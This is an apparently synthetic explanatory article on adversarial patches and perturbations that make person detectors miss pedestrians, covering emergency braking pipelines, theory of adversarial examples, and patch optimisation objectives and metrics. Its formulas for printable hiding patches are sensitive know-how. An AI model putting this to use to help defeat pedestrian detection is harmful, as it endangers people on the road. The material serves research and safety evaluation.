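# Adversarial attacks that hide people from machine perception

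## How a machine judges that a person is there

Adversarial attacks on person detection deliberately change what a sensor records to make a machine miss a person in plain view. They matter because many safety systems act on the output of a learned estimator, a trained model that turns sensor data into a number, such as the probability that a person is present. In automatic emergency braking, for example, a camera, sometimes with radar, covers the road ahead, software estimates whether someone is in the way, and the car brakes if the driver does not. The safety system is the whole chain from the sensor to the protective action. If an input pushes the estimate low enough, the rest of the chain acts as though no one were there.

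A machine can miss a person even when no one is trying to hide them. In a night test for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, a Honda CR-V drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin crossing at a crosswalk. The mannequin wore black clothes with reflective strips at the joints and along the limbs, an arrangement that helps human drivers recognise a walking person. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, found that the Honda never slowed for the mannequin with the strips, whatever the street lighting, but did slow for it in plain black when the street lights were on. A Mazda CX-5 did not slow for the strips either, while a Subaru Forester avoided the mannequin in all but one of its 53 trials.

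Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have treated the strips as separate fragments rather than as one human outline, but they do not know. Nobody watching from the roadside can tell whether a car that fails to brake missed the person or detected her and then discarded the detection at a later stage.

### From the sensor to the brakes

Detection starts with cameras, radar and, on some vehicles, lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The system can miss a person at this stage because too little usable signal reaches the sensors. When the German motoring club ADAC tested pedestrian detection in a hall that simulates bad weather, one manufacturer's system practically stopped working in rain and fog, according to Origo's *Ködben, esőben szenvednek a gyalogosfelismerők* (2026).

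The sensor data then go into a neural network, a model with many layers of numerical filters that are adjusted during training on labelled examples. The network relies on statistical regularities in its training images rather than a written definition of a person, so someone who looks unlike the people in those images can score low even if a human would easily see her.

A person detector is a network that draws boxes around people and gives each box a confidence score. It first produces many candidate boxes. According to *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a typical detector gives each candidate four numbers for position and size, a probability for each type of object, and in some designs an "objectness" score for whether the box contains any object. One-stage detectors predict all of this directly. Two-stage detectors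 first propose regions that may contain objects and then classify them, so the second stage can't detect a person if the first stage never proposes a region containing them.

The software then discards any box whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Suppose a detector calculates this score by multiplying objectness by the probability of "person", and that the threshold is 0.50. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show what happens when the person puts on a pattern that lowers only objectness.

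| Candidate box | Objectness | Probability of "person" | Score | Objectness with pattern | Score with pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, tight around the person | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| B, shifted slightly sideways | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| C, on a lamp post | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 |

Boxes A and B pass the threshold without the pattern, but no box passes with it. The detector still gives box A a score of 0.46, which is far from a confident judgment that the road is clear, yet the stages after the threshold receive an empty list. An attacker therefore only has to push the score below the threshold, not all the way to zero.

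Setting the threshold near zero would fix this, but the lamp post would then count as a person too. Any threshold is a compromise between missing people and braking when no one is there. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article on the US regulator's emergency-braking rule, mentions truckers' complaints of brakes triggered by guardrails and the shadows of overpasses. It also mentions an investigation into trucks that in some cases came to a complete stop in a travel lane with nothing in front of them.

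Boxes A and B mark the same person, and the software has to remove one of them. It usually does this by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, discards any other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the remaining boxes. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If A and B are each 50 pixels wide and 150 high, and B sits 10 pixels to the right, they share 40 × 150 = 6,000 pixels and together cover 9,000. Their IoU is 0.67, so with an overlap limit of 0.50 the software discards B, the lower-scoring box. It would also discard B if B marked a second person walking half-hidden behind the first, because the procedure can't distinguish that case from a duplicate. Some newer detectors, based on transformers, don't need this step.

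All of this runs again on every frame. The tracker links detections across frames, so that slightly shifted boxes count as one object with a speed and a heading. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they accept an object, then keep it through short gaps. They can miss a person if detections are too rare to start a track, or lose one if a gap lasts too long. Because trackers tolerate short gaps, many attacks on the detector don't affect them. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey, cites work in which an attack might need more than 98% success against the detector to change what the tracker does. The survey also covers attacks that slow perception down. One of them, SlowTrack, overloads the tracker and slowed a camera-based perception chain by an average factor of 28, a delay that may leave the software registering a person too late to respond.

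The planner takes the tracked objects, predicts where each will go and checks whether any of them conflicts with the car's route. The best-documented failure at this stage is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Hard braking stops a car from that speed in about three seconds. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then switched between the two several times before briefly labelling her a bicycle. It discarded her tracking history each time it changed the label, and without a history it usually assumed that she was standing still. When it kept a label long enough to build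 up some history, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane. Neither prediction put her in the car's path, and the software placed her fully in it only 1.2 seconds before impact.

Even then the car did not brake. Uber had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms, and the car travelled nearly 19 metres in that second. By then the collision was unavoidable, and the design did not allow full braking just to soften an impact. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through revised software, which kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer had the delay. Uber said this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the actual impact.

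Production cars can also fail after recognising a pedestrian. Origo reports that in ADAC's bad-weather tests, a Mercedes-Benz CLA recognised the pedestrian dummy, began to brake, then released the brakes and ran it over. A Tesla recognised the dummy in every condition but several times did not react.

### Presence and value

In Tempe the sensors registered that something was there, but the system misjudged where it was going and whether that mattered. An estimate of presence is a judgment of whether someone is there, and the standard example is the detector's confidence score. An estimate of value is a judgment of how near, fast, at risk or important an already detected person or object is. Some systems learn a single number for how good or bad an entire situation is, which is also an estimate of value.

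A person has low salience when an estimator scores her as absent or unimportant, so that later stages ignore her. For presence, this means a confidence score below the threshold, and for a value such as distance, it means an estimate on the side of a cut-off where the planner does nothing. Suppose a car closes on a pedestrian at 10 metres per second and brakes when the time to collision falls below 2.5 seconds. If she is 20 metres away, the time is 2.0 seconds and the car should brake. If the software estimates her distance as 30 metres, it calculates 3.0 seconds and the car does not brake. Her box could still have a confidence score of 0.95 throughout, so a test that counts missing boxes would record no failure.

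Researchers have deliberately made a system misjudge an object's position while still detecting the object. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), a fixed camouflage pattern shifted an object's estimated position as the approaching car's viewing angle changed, by 0.31 metres at first and 0.91 metres by the end. The object seemed to drift into the car's path, and the car braked hard unnecessarily. This error made the object seem more of a hazard, whereas an attacker who wanted someone hurt would need the opposite error.

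### Attacks and the people behind them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by optimisation, that makes a model err. Roughly, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the input in whatever direction moves the model's score towards the desired error. An adversarial patch is a perturbation confined to one region but unlimited in strength there, so someone can print it on a board or a shirt. A hiding attack makes a detector miss a real object, while an appearing attack makes it report an object that does not exist. In a car, a hiding attack usually leads to a failure to brake, and an appearing attack to a needless emergency stop.

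An attack's chance of success depends heavily on how much the attacker knows about the target model. In a white-box attack, she has the model itself, including its parameters, and computes the perturbation on it directly. In a transfer attack, she computes the perturbation on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the target. Nguyen and colleagues note that transfer between different detectors is difficult because models trained differently may rely on different features, and that computing the attack on several substitutes at once makes transfer more likely. Outsiders rarely have a carmaker's model, so white-box results on public detectors are better evidence of how fragile such models can be than of what an outsider could do to a particular car.

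Many of the people who use these attacks want to hide themselves, for privacy. PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026) describes a shirt by the Berlin artist Simon Weckert, who developed its pattern with the help of another AI model and tested it on YOLO, a widely used open-source detector. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, Rachele Didero, who founded a clothing brand of this kind, points out that people can refuse cookies online but can't opt out of cameras in the street. The same article relays a caution that a controlled test against one model proves little about cameras in public. Clothing that defeated detectors in general would also make its wearer harder for an approaching car to detect.

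A victim will not usually agree to wear the pattern, so someone who wants to endanger another person has to alter the surroundings or interfere with the camera data. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of AI that controls physical machines, lists attacks that change how the road surface looks to prevent detection, and one that intercepts camera data before the operating system processes it. Interfering with the data requires access to the vehicle, and a person with that access may have simpler ways to do harm.

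Detection often fails without anyone intending it. ADAC tested six current cars at night in autumn 2026, and all six detected a child dummy in dark clothing. When the dummy wore reflective clothing and a school bag, nearly every system failed, as *ADAC-Studie* (2026) reports. ADAC blames the software that classifies road users more than the hardware. Its spokesman told dpa-AFX that reflective strips close to the ground may cause the error, according to wallstreet-online's *Notbremssystem übersieht Kinder in Warnkleidung*. The test shows that ordinary clothing can stop a production system from braking without any optimisation, but it is not evidence that a deliberate attack would work.

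### How researchers count success

Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an attack has its intended effect, and it means little without knowing what counted as a trial. If a patch hides a pedestrian in 60 of the 100 frames that a car records on its approach, the success rate per frame is 60%. If each approach is one trial and success means a collision, the same patch may score zero, because the tracker kept following the pedestrian through the missed frames and the car stopped. Definitions differ even for single images. Nguyen and colleagues cite one method whose developers count a success only when every box in the image disappears.

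Average precision (AP) measures a detector's accuracy over all thresholds, on a scale from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real people it finds. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision tends to fall. AP is the area under the curve of precision plotted against recall. A box normally counts as correct if its IoU with a hand-drawn box reaches a set level, often 0.50.

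A hiding attack usually lowers AP, but it can hide a person without doing so, because AP depends on the order of the scores and not on their size. In the example with the lamp post, the pattern cut the person's best score from 0.82 to 0.46. That box still ranks above the lamp post's 0.31, so AP for the image stays at 100, but a car with a threshold of 0.50 receives no box. An attack can also lower AP without hiding anybody, by filling an image with high-scoring false boxes. The false negative rate, which is the share of real people missed at the threshold the system uses, is often a better measure of safety than AP.

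### Kinds of evidence

Theory can explain why a small change to an input moves a score so far, and for some defences it can prove that no attack within a stated class will succeed, though the proof doesn't cover attacks outside that class. Tests on stored images measure only how far a given attack lowers a given detector's scores on a given set of pictures. These tests are common because they are cheap and easy to repeat, but they don't show whether a pattern still works once it has been printed, creased or seen in different light. Physical tests check this by putting the printed pattern in front of a real camera, usually with a handful of people and places.

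Unlike these tests, simulated driving involves a car that reacts, so the system's actions change what it perceives next. Engineers call this a closed loop. Simulation can show whether missed detections lead to a collision, but only as far as the simulator resembles the road, which researchers do not always check. Tests on production vehicles show whether those cars will brake, but seldom which stage failed, because the software is closed. The samples are also small, with three car models in the IIHS study and six in ADAC's. ADAC's spokesman warned that the results do not carry over from one car to another.

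## Why a small change can lower a detector's score

Researchers first found adversarial perturbations in image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture one label and draw no boxes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for tiny changes that would make a trained network mislabel a picture, and reliably found them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell the changed pictures from the originals. After such changes, a classifier that judged whether a photograph contained a car no longer recognised cars it had recognised before. In one comparison, the crafted changes caused an error on every picture, while random noise of the same size caused errors on only 2.2%. Many of the changed pictures also fooled networks with a different design or different training data.

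Multiplication and addition are enough to explain why a small change can lower a detector's score. Researchers first guessed that the cause was the complexity of deep networks, and that a network's errors sit in tiny isolated pockets between the pictures it handles correctly. The simpler explanation soon replaced this one.

### The arithmetic of many small changes

A linear model multiplies each input (for a picture, the brightness of one pixel in one colour) by a fixed weight, then adds up the products and a constant. Its score is w·x + b, where x is the list of inputs, w the list of weights and b the constant. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that even this model is vulnerable to small changes in the input if it has enough inputs.

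Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. To lower the score as far as possible, she darkens every input with a positive weight by ε and brightens every input with a negative weight by ε. Each input then takes ε times the size of its weight off the score, so the largest possible drop is

ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a person classifier has 10,000 inputs that range from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every input by ε = 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score. This change is about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture and is hard to see. Each changed input lowers the score by only 0.0002, but all 10,000 together lower it by 2, which would take a score of 1.5 to −0.5. The model converts a score s into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so its estimated probability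 that a person is present falls from 0.82 to 0.38. With a threshold of 0.50, the classifier no longer detects the person.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each input goes up or down by 0.02. The pixels change by as much as before, but most of the contributions cancel. The sum of n independent terms of equal size is typically about √n times one term, which here is 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, so the probability stays at about 0.82. To push the score below zero, the sum would have to be 75 times its typical size, which never happens in practice.

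So the grain in a night-time camera image and an adversarial perturbation can be equally strong but have very different effects, because the perturbation lines up with the weights and the grain is random. In this example, the aligned change is √n = 100 times as effective as the random one, and the advantage grows with the number of inputs, n. A colour frame of two million pixels has six million inputs, so √n is about 2,450.

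Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear model trained to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s. An ε of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large ε, but the pixels in these pictures are nearly all pure black or white, and people could still read the digits easily. The perturbation looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

### Following the gradient

Close to any given picture, a deep network behaves roughly like a single weighted sum. The gradient of the score with respect to the input takes the place of the weights. It gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel alone changed. Training software already computes gradients of this kind. Gradient descent adjusts the weights during training, but an attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the picture instead.

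The version that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step and moves every input value by ε in the harmful direction. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a deep network misread 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Training a network on random changes of the same size gave almost no protection, and it still misread 86.2% of the attacked digits. On an ImageNet photograph, a change equal to the smallest brightness step of an 8-bit image was enough to change the label.

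Stronger attacks take many small steps. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set out the standard procedure, known as projected gradient descent. Adapted to hiding, each step is

new x = P[x − α × sign(gradient of s at x)],

where s is the score to be lowered, α is a small step size, and P moves any input that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to that limit. For a person detector, s is some summary of the confidence scores of the boxes around the person. The attacker recomputes the gradient after every step because the old one describes only the immediate surroundings of the old picture.

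The linear view also suggests why transfer attacks can work without the target's gradient. On this view, different models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a change that lines up with one model's weights partly lines up with another's. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

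### Strength instead of spread

A patch can lower the score as much as a faint perturbation spread over the whole picture, because it changes fewer inputs by a larger amount. In the invented classifier, suppose a patch covers 400 of the 10,000 inputs, all of them mid-grey at 0.5. The attacker can turn each one fully black or white, a change of 0.5, so the score falls by 400 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 2. This is the same drop as before, but the patch changes only 4% of the inputs. With equal weights, only the total amount of change matters, and it is 200 in both cases. With unequal weights, the attacker can lower the score further by putting the patch where the weights are large.

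A patch is easy to see, but that only helps expose the attack if a person checks the image. Patches also suit physical attacks better than changes spread across the whole image, because an attacker can't adjust the brightness of the surrounding sky and road. In a deep network, however, changes as large as a patch move the image well outside the region where the first gradient is a good guide to the score. The attacker therefore needs many steps, and results about small perturbations apply only loosely to patches.

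### Is linearity the real cause?

The arithmetic shows that many small changes can be enough to lower a detector's score, but it may not explain the errors of trained deep networks. Salvatore and colleagues note that researchers still have no consensus on why adversarial examples exist.

Many networks are exactly linear within small regions of the space of possible pictures. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the regions on the straight line from a picture to its adversarial version and found that the line crossed many of them, more than lines in random directions did. The network is therefore not one linear function all the way from the original to the attacked picture. It could still be roughly linear, because the slope can change at each crossing and still point roughly the same way. Salvatore and colleagues add that it is hard to explain by linearity why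 attacks with many steps beat attacks with one.

In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin argued that a network's boundary between classes can lean so that it passes very close to real pictures, in directions in which real pictures hardly vary. Training would do little to correct the lean, because the training pictures contain almost no variation in those directions.

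### Patterns that people do not use

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that small changes can fool a network because of the data it learns from. They call any function of the picture a feature, and a feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if that correlation survives the worst small change an attacker can make, and non-robust otherwise. Ordinary training rewards a network for using every useful feature, including patterns too faint or strange for people to notice.

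Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They gave each training picture a random new class, then added a small perturbation that made an existing network classify the picture as that class. For example, a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" and contain a faint pattern that made the network classify it as a cat. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and about 10% by guessing. In a harsher version, all pictures of a given class got the same wrong label, so their visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and the new network still scored 43.7%.

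These results are hard to explain if the perturbations are meaningless noise. They also help explain why an attack made for one network can work on another, since two networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same faint patterns. If person detectors rely on such patterns too, an attacker can suppress them without changing anything a bystander would use to recognise a person.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples may have other causes, and they cite some that Preetum Nakkiran built without using non-robust features. *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) describes later findings that non-robust features help in supervised learning but do poorly in self-supervised learning, which uses no labels, and when a network moves to a new task. These findings make the features seem less like general properties of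 images, but the objection is weaker for person detectors, which mostly learn from labelled examples.

### Ordinary errors in a space with many dimensions

The third explanation is that the mistakes networks make on noisy pictures already imply that there are errors very close to the clean picture, as Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

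Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every input, and the model gets a fraction μ of the noisy pictures wrong. If the model is linear, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs, so a typical noisy version lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away from the original. A model that fails on one noisy picture in a hundred therefore has an error more than 20 times closer than the noisy pictures themselves. In three dimensions the typical noisy point would be only 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error, which is why everyday intuition fails here.

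Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured both quantities on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The results for most images were close to the linear prediction, but there were exceptions. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted an error at a distance of 0.246, but an attack found one at 0.024. A network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits also departed from the prediction. It withstood small perturbations better but did no better in noise.

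*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) offers some contrary evidence. It used a controlled visual task where the true boundary between classes was known. Ordinary test errors lay near that boundary, where the pictures were hard to classify, but adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. When the attack could use only pictures that the task itself might have produced, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Ordinary mistakes on clean pictures therefore can't account for most adversarial ones. This objection doesn't apply to Ford and colleagues' argument, which is based on errors on noisy pictures, because the task would not have produced those pictures either.

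Their explanation is appealing for road safety because it links deliberate attacks to failures that a manufacturer can measure without an attacker. However, the link varies by type of failure. Training against attacks improved performance under noise and blur but worsened it in severe fog and low contrast.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) looks for the cause inside the network. It starts from the idea that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is a direction in the layer's activity, and with so many features the directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly raises or lowers others. This does little harm on normal pictures, where few features are active at once. But an attacker can activate many features a little, so that their side effects add up on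 the one she wants to change. This sum works like the one over pixels, with features as the small terms.

In a toy network that squeezed 100 features into 20 units, making the features rarer caused the network to pack in more of them, and its vulnerability generally rose. Training the network to resist attacks reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, the packing could not be controlled and could be measured only indirectly, so the experiments tested only how robustness affects packing. More robust versions seemed to pack in fewer features. Many-step attacks on ResNet18 also activated 2.8 times as many features in its last stage as clean pictures did.

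*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that such packing is normal, citing ResNet-18, which computes 1,000 class scores from only 512 numbers. A detector with only a few classes doesn't have this shortage of numbers at its output, though its inner layers may.

A network can be vulnerable to small changes before it has been trained. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved this for randomly weighted convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that a single gradient step is enough to find a change that causes an error. For a typical picture with d inputs, the step is 1/√d of the picture's length as a vector, up to a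 constant factor, and essentially no smaller change would work.

In the proof, with high probability, the output for the original picture is at most some number a in size, and the gradient there has length at least C. Within a distance of 2a/C the gradient changes by at most C/3, so the slope stays at or above 2C/3. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so a positive output turns negative. In effect, this makes the linear explanation rigorous, because the network stays close enough to linear over the distance needed to change the output's sign. It also shows that predictive patterns in the data can't be the only cause of adversarial examples, since an untrained network has learned none. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their width and smooth activation functions, and it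 does not cover trained detectors.

Salvatore and colleagues measured how much of the space of possible pictures a trained network assigns to one class. They started from random noise, adjusted it along the gradient until the network's confidence in a class such as "cat" exceeded 90%, and repeated this many times. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, and nearly all of them looked like noise. Real photographs of one class varied in only 10 to 20 directions. If the "cat" region extends in almost every direction, a picture of a dog is likely to lie close to it.

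Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had regions with about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, and training against attacks might make a network robust in some other way and shrink the regions as a side effect. The networks were also all classifiers, so the measurements don't cover the region relevant to a hiding attack, which is the set of pictures in which a detector finds nobody.

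### From pixels to printed patterns

All these results assume that the attacker sets the exact value of each input. Someone who prints a pattern can't do that, because a printer can't reproduce every colour, the lens blurs neighbouring dots together, and fabric folds. Suppose a fraction p of the invented classifier's inputs still change in the intended direction and the rest change in the opposite one. The score then falls by 2 × (2p − 1) instead of 2. To bring it from 1.5 down to zero, p must be at least 0.875, so the attack fails if more than one input in eight changes in the wrong direction.

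Distance and motion add to the problem. A pattern on a distant pedestrian covers few pixels, so the camera averages out its fine detail. As the car approaches, the pattern grows, tilts and moves across the frame, so the same printed dot is multiplied by different weights from one frame to the next.

There are also reasons to expect some attacks to survive. When Goodfellow and colleagues varied the strength of a perturbation while keeping its direction, the errors persisted over wide, continuous ranges of strength, so a pattern may only need to be roughly right. An attacker can also optimise one pattern over many sizes and angles. The mathematics does not determine which of these effects is larger for a given printer, camera and detector.

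## Tests on stored images of patches that hide people

Before printing a patch that hides people, an attacker has to find a pattern that works on more than one photograph. She can do this entirely on a computer, by pasting the same pattern onto people in many stored pictures and adjusting it until a detector gives all those people low scores. Researchers then test the pattern by pasting it onto people in pictures that were not used in the search.

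### One pattern for many pictures

Let x be a picture, P the patch, and t a random choice of size, angle and lighting. A(P, x, t) is the picture with the altered patch pasted onto each person. The attacker looks for the patch that minimises

E[s(A(P, x, t))] + λ × TV(P).

The score s summarises the detector's confidence that people are present. It is often the highest score of any box, because a single box above the threshold is enough to reveal a person. E is the average over many pictures and random choices of t, without which the search could produce a pattern that works only for one person in one pose and one light. The attacker follows the gradient, as in attacks on whole pictures, but changes only the pixels of the patch.

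TV is the total variation, a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. If p(i, j) is the value of the pixel in row i and column j, then

TV(P) = Σ √[(p(i, j) − p(i+1, j))² + (p(i, j) − p(i, j+1))²].

An even grey patch has a total variation of zero. In a chessboard of single black (0) and white (1) pixels, nearly every pixel adds √2 to the total, and a distant camera would blur the pattern into grey. The weight λ sets how much attack strength the attacker gives up for a smoother pattern.

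### The first patch for people

Early patches against detectors targeted objects such as stop signs, which all look nearly the same. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, extended the method to people, who vary in clothing, pose and build. They also penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce.

They attacked YOLOv2 using pictures from INRIA, a collection that mostly shows whole pedestrians. They treated the detector's own boxes on the unaltered pictures as the correct answers, so average precision (AP) without a patch is 100 by definition, and the test ignores anyone YOLOv2 had already missed. One patch lowered the objectness score, another lowered the probability of "person", and a third lowered the product of the two. A patch of random noise served as a control.

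| Pattern on the people | AP | Recall at a threshold of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100% |
| Random noise | 94.02 | 87.14% |
| Lowers probability of "person" | 82.08 | 77.58% |
| Lowers the product | 42.8 | 39.31% |
| Lowers objectness | 25.53 | 26.46% |

At this threshold, covering part of the body with noise removed 13% of the detections, and the objectness patch removed 74%. The difference is good evidence that the patch exploits a weakness in YOLOv2 as well as blocking the view of the body. When the patch failed, it was usually off-centre on the person.

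Lowering the probability of "person" worked badly because it tended to change the label instead of removing the box. One of the patches that lowered the product came to resemble a teddy bear. A car may still brake for a person whose box is labelled "teddy bear". The objectness patch was less tied to one class. *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) also found that patches trained to suppress one kind of object suppressed others.

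Some newer detectors, such as YOLOv10, have no objectness score. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv10 by directly lowering its confidence in "person". They also tested plain grey squares. With squares on about half the people and others scattered at random, AP fell from 59 to 52. Optimised patches lowered AP by up to 16 points more in the simplest version of the experiment.

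### Confidence, position and duplicate removal

Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, argue that when an attack targets only one part of a detector, the other parts can compensate. Their patch minimises a weighted sum of three terms, plus a penalty on its appearance:

- Confidence: the average score c of all boxes labelled "person" above a cut-off.
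- Box position: the average of IoU × c, where the IoU is between a predicted box and a person's true box. The detector can lower this term by moving or reshaping the box as well as by lowering its score.
- Non-maximum suppression: the average of log(1 + exp(IoU − τ)) × c₁ × c₂ over pairs of high-scoring boxes, where τ is the overlap limit for removing duplicates.

The third term grows as boxes overlap, so minimising it pushes them apart. Yan and colleagues suggest the opposite, that the term can make boxes overlap so much that they eliminate each other. Even if the boxes did overlap that much, non-maximum suppression would always keep the highest-scoring box in a group. The third term can therefore help to hide a person only by lowering the scores. By separating the boxes, it may even leave more of them around the person.

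When the attacker trained the patch on the target detector, it reduced AP on INRIA to between 0.89 (YOLOv2) and 28.40 (Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector). AP fell to 7.42 on YOLOv8 and 6.95 on YOLOv9. Removing any of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5.

Yan and colleagues list higher AP for the 2019 patch than for the new method on all eight detectors, but the comparison may overstate the new method's advantage. Two of the older patch's figures, 8.74 on YOLOv3-tiny and 39.41 on Faster R-CNN, are identical to those in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors* (Hu, Kung and colleagues, 2021). Those figures came from a patch trained only on YOLOv2, so the older patch may have been tested on models it was not trained against.

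### When AP falls but the detector still finds the person

An attack that moves or splits boxes can lower AP without hiding anyone. Suppose a detector boxes only the top 60 rows of a person who is 150 pixels high. The IoU with the box around her whole body is 60/150 = 0.40, which is below the usual threshold of 0.50. In the AP calculation, she counts as missed and the detector's box counts as a false alarm, although the detector has found her head and chest. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows pictures in which AP drops almost to zero while every person still has at least one box. The usual attack success rate has the same flaw because it uses the same overlap threshold.

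They propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate. A person counts as hidden only if no predicted box touches their true box, and a picture counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden. On Faster R-CNN, random noise gave an AP of 82.50 and hid somebody in 23.07% of the pictures. A patch from T-SEA, an earlier method designed for transfer, gave a much lower AP of 53.39 but hid somebody in only 26.03% of the pictures, barely more than noise did.

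The new measure is also flawed, because it counts a picture as a successful attack if the detector misses just one person in a crowd, even a distant figure on the pavement. This helps explain why random noise succeeds in 16% to 23% of pictures, depending on the detector. The 2019 patch succeeds in 19% to 32%, so much of its apparent success may come from covering people up.

Cao and colleagues assume that a car would slow for any box that touches a pedestrian. This is plausible, but tests on stored images can't confirm it. A box around only the pedestrian's upper body might also cause a camera-based system to misjudge the pedestrian's distance.

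Their own attack minimises the product of a box's objectness, its probability of "person" and its IoU with the largest person in the picture. Multiplying the three concentrates the attack on confident boxes that closely fit that person. A patch trained this way on YOLOv2 hid somebody in 47.46% of the pictures when tested on Faster R-CNN. Minimising IoU alone failed on every picture, because the box moved but its score stayed high.

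### Patches that look natural

A pattern optimised pixel by pixel is usually garish, so a guard or passer-by may notice it. Hu and colleagues therefore searched among pictures from a generative adversarial network, a model that learns to produce realistic images by training against a second network that learns to tell them from real ones. The generator turns a list of numbers, z, into a picture G(z). The attacker follows the gradient with respect to z instead of the pixels, so the patch is always a picture the generator can produce, such as a dog. She also keeps every number in z between −τ and τ, where τ is now a limit she chooses. A larger τ allows stronger patches, but they look less realistic.

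In a survey of 24 people, 8.3% judged a 2019 patch natural, compared with 66.7% and 75.0% for two of the dog patches. The natural patches were weaker attacks, however. On YOLOv2, the 2019 patch lowered AP to 2.13, while the natural patch lowered it to 12.06. The 2019 patch also did better than the natural patches on the other five detectors, even when the natural patches had been trained on those detectors. Hu and colleagues consider this trade-off inevitable, because detectors learn from large collections of ordinary pictures to ignore the variation in those pictures.

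Later work supports the trade-off between naturalness and attack strength within a single method, but suggests that better generators reduce it. In *MVPatch* (2023), raising the weight on naturalness increased a naturalness score from 35.59 to 81.01 and weakened the attack. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) used a diffusion model, a newer kind of image generator. Its patches received 69.29% of votes for naturalness, compared with 14.03% for Hu and colleagues' patches, and were also stronger attacks.

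*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) built camouflage patterns from irregular patches of colour in a fixed palette and put them on computer-generated people. Compared with unoptimised reference patterns, these lowered AP by about 37% on average across several YOLO models, including some that the patterns were not made for.

### Patches that nobody wears

All these patterns sit on the person they hide, but a victim is unlikely to wear one. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, trained a patch to work anywhere in the picture by maximising

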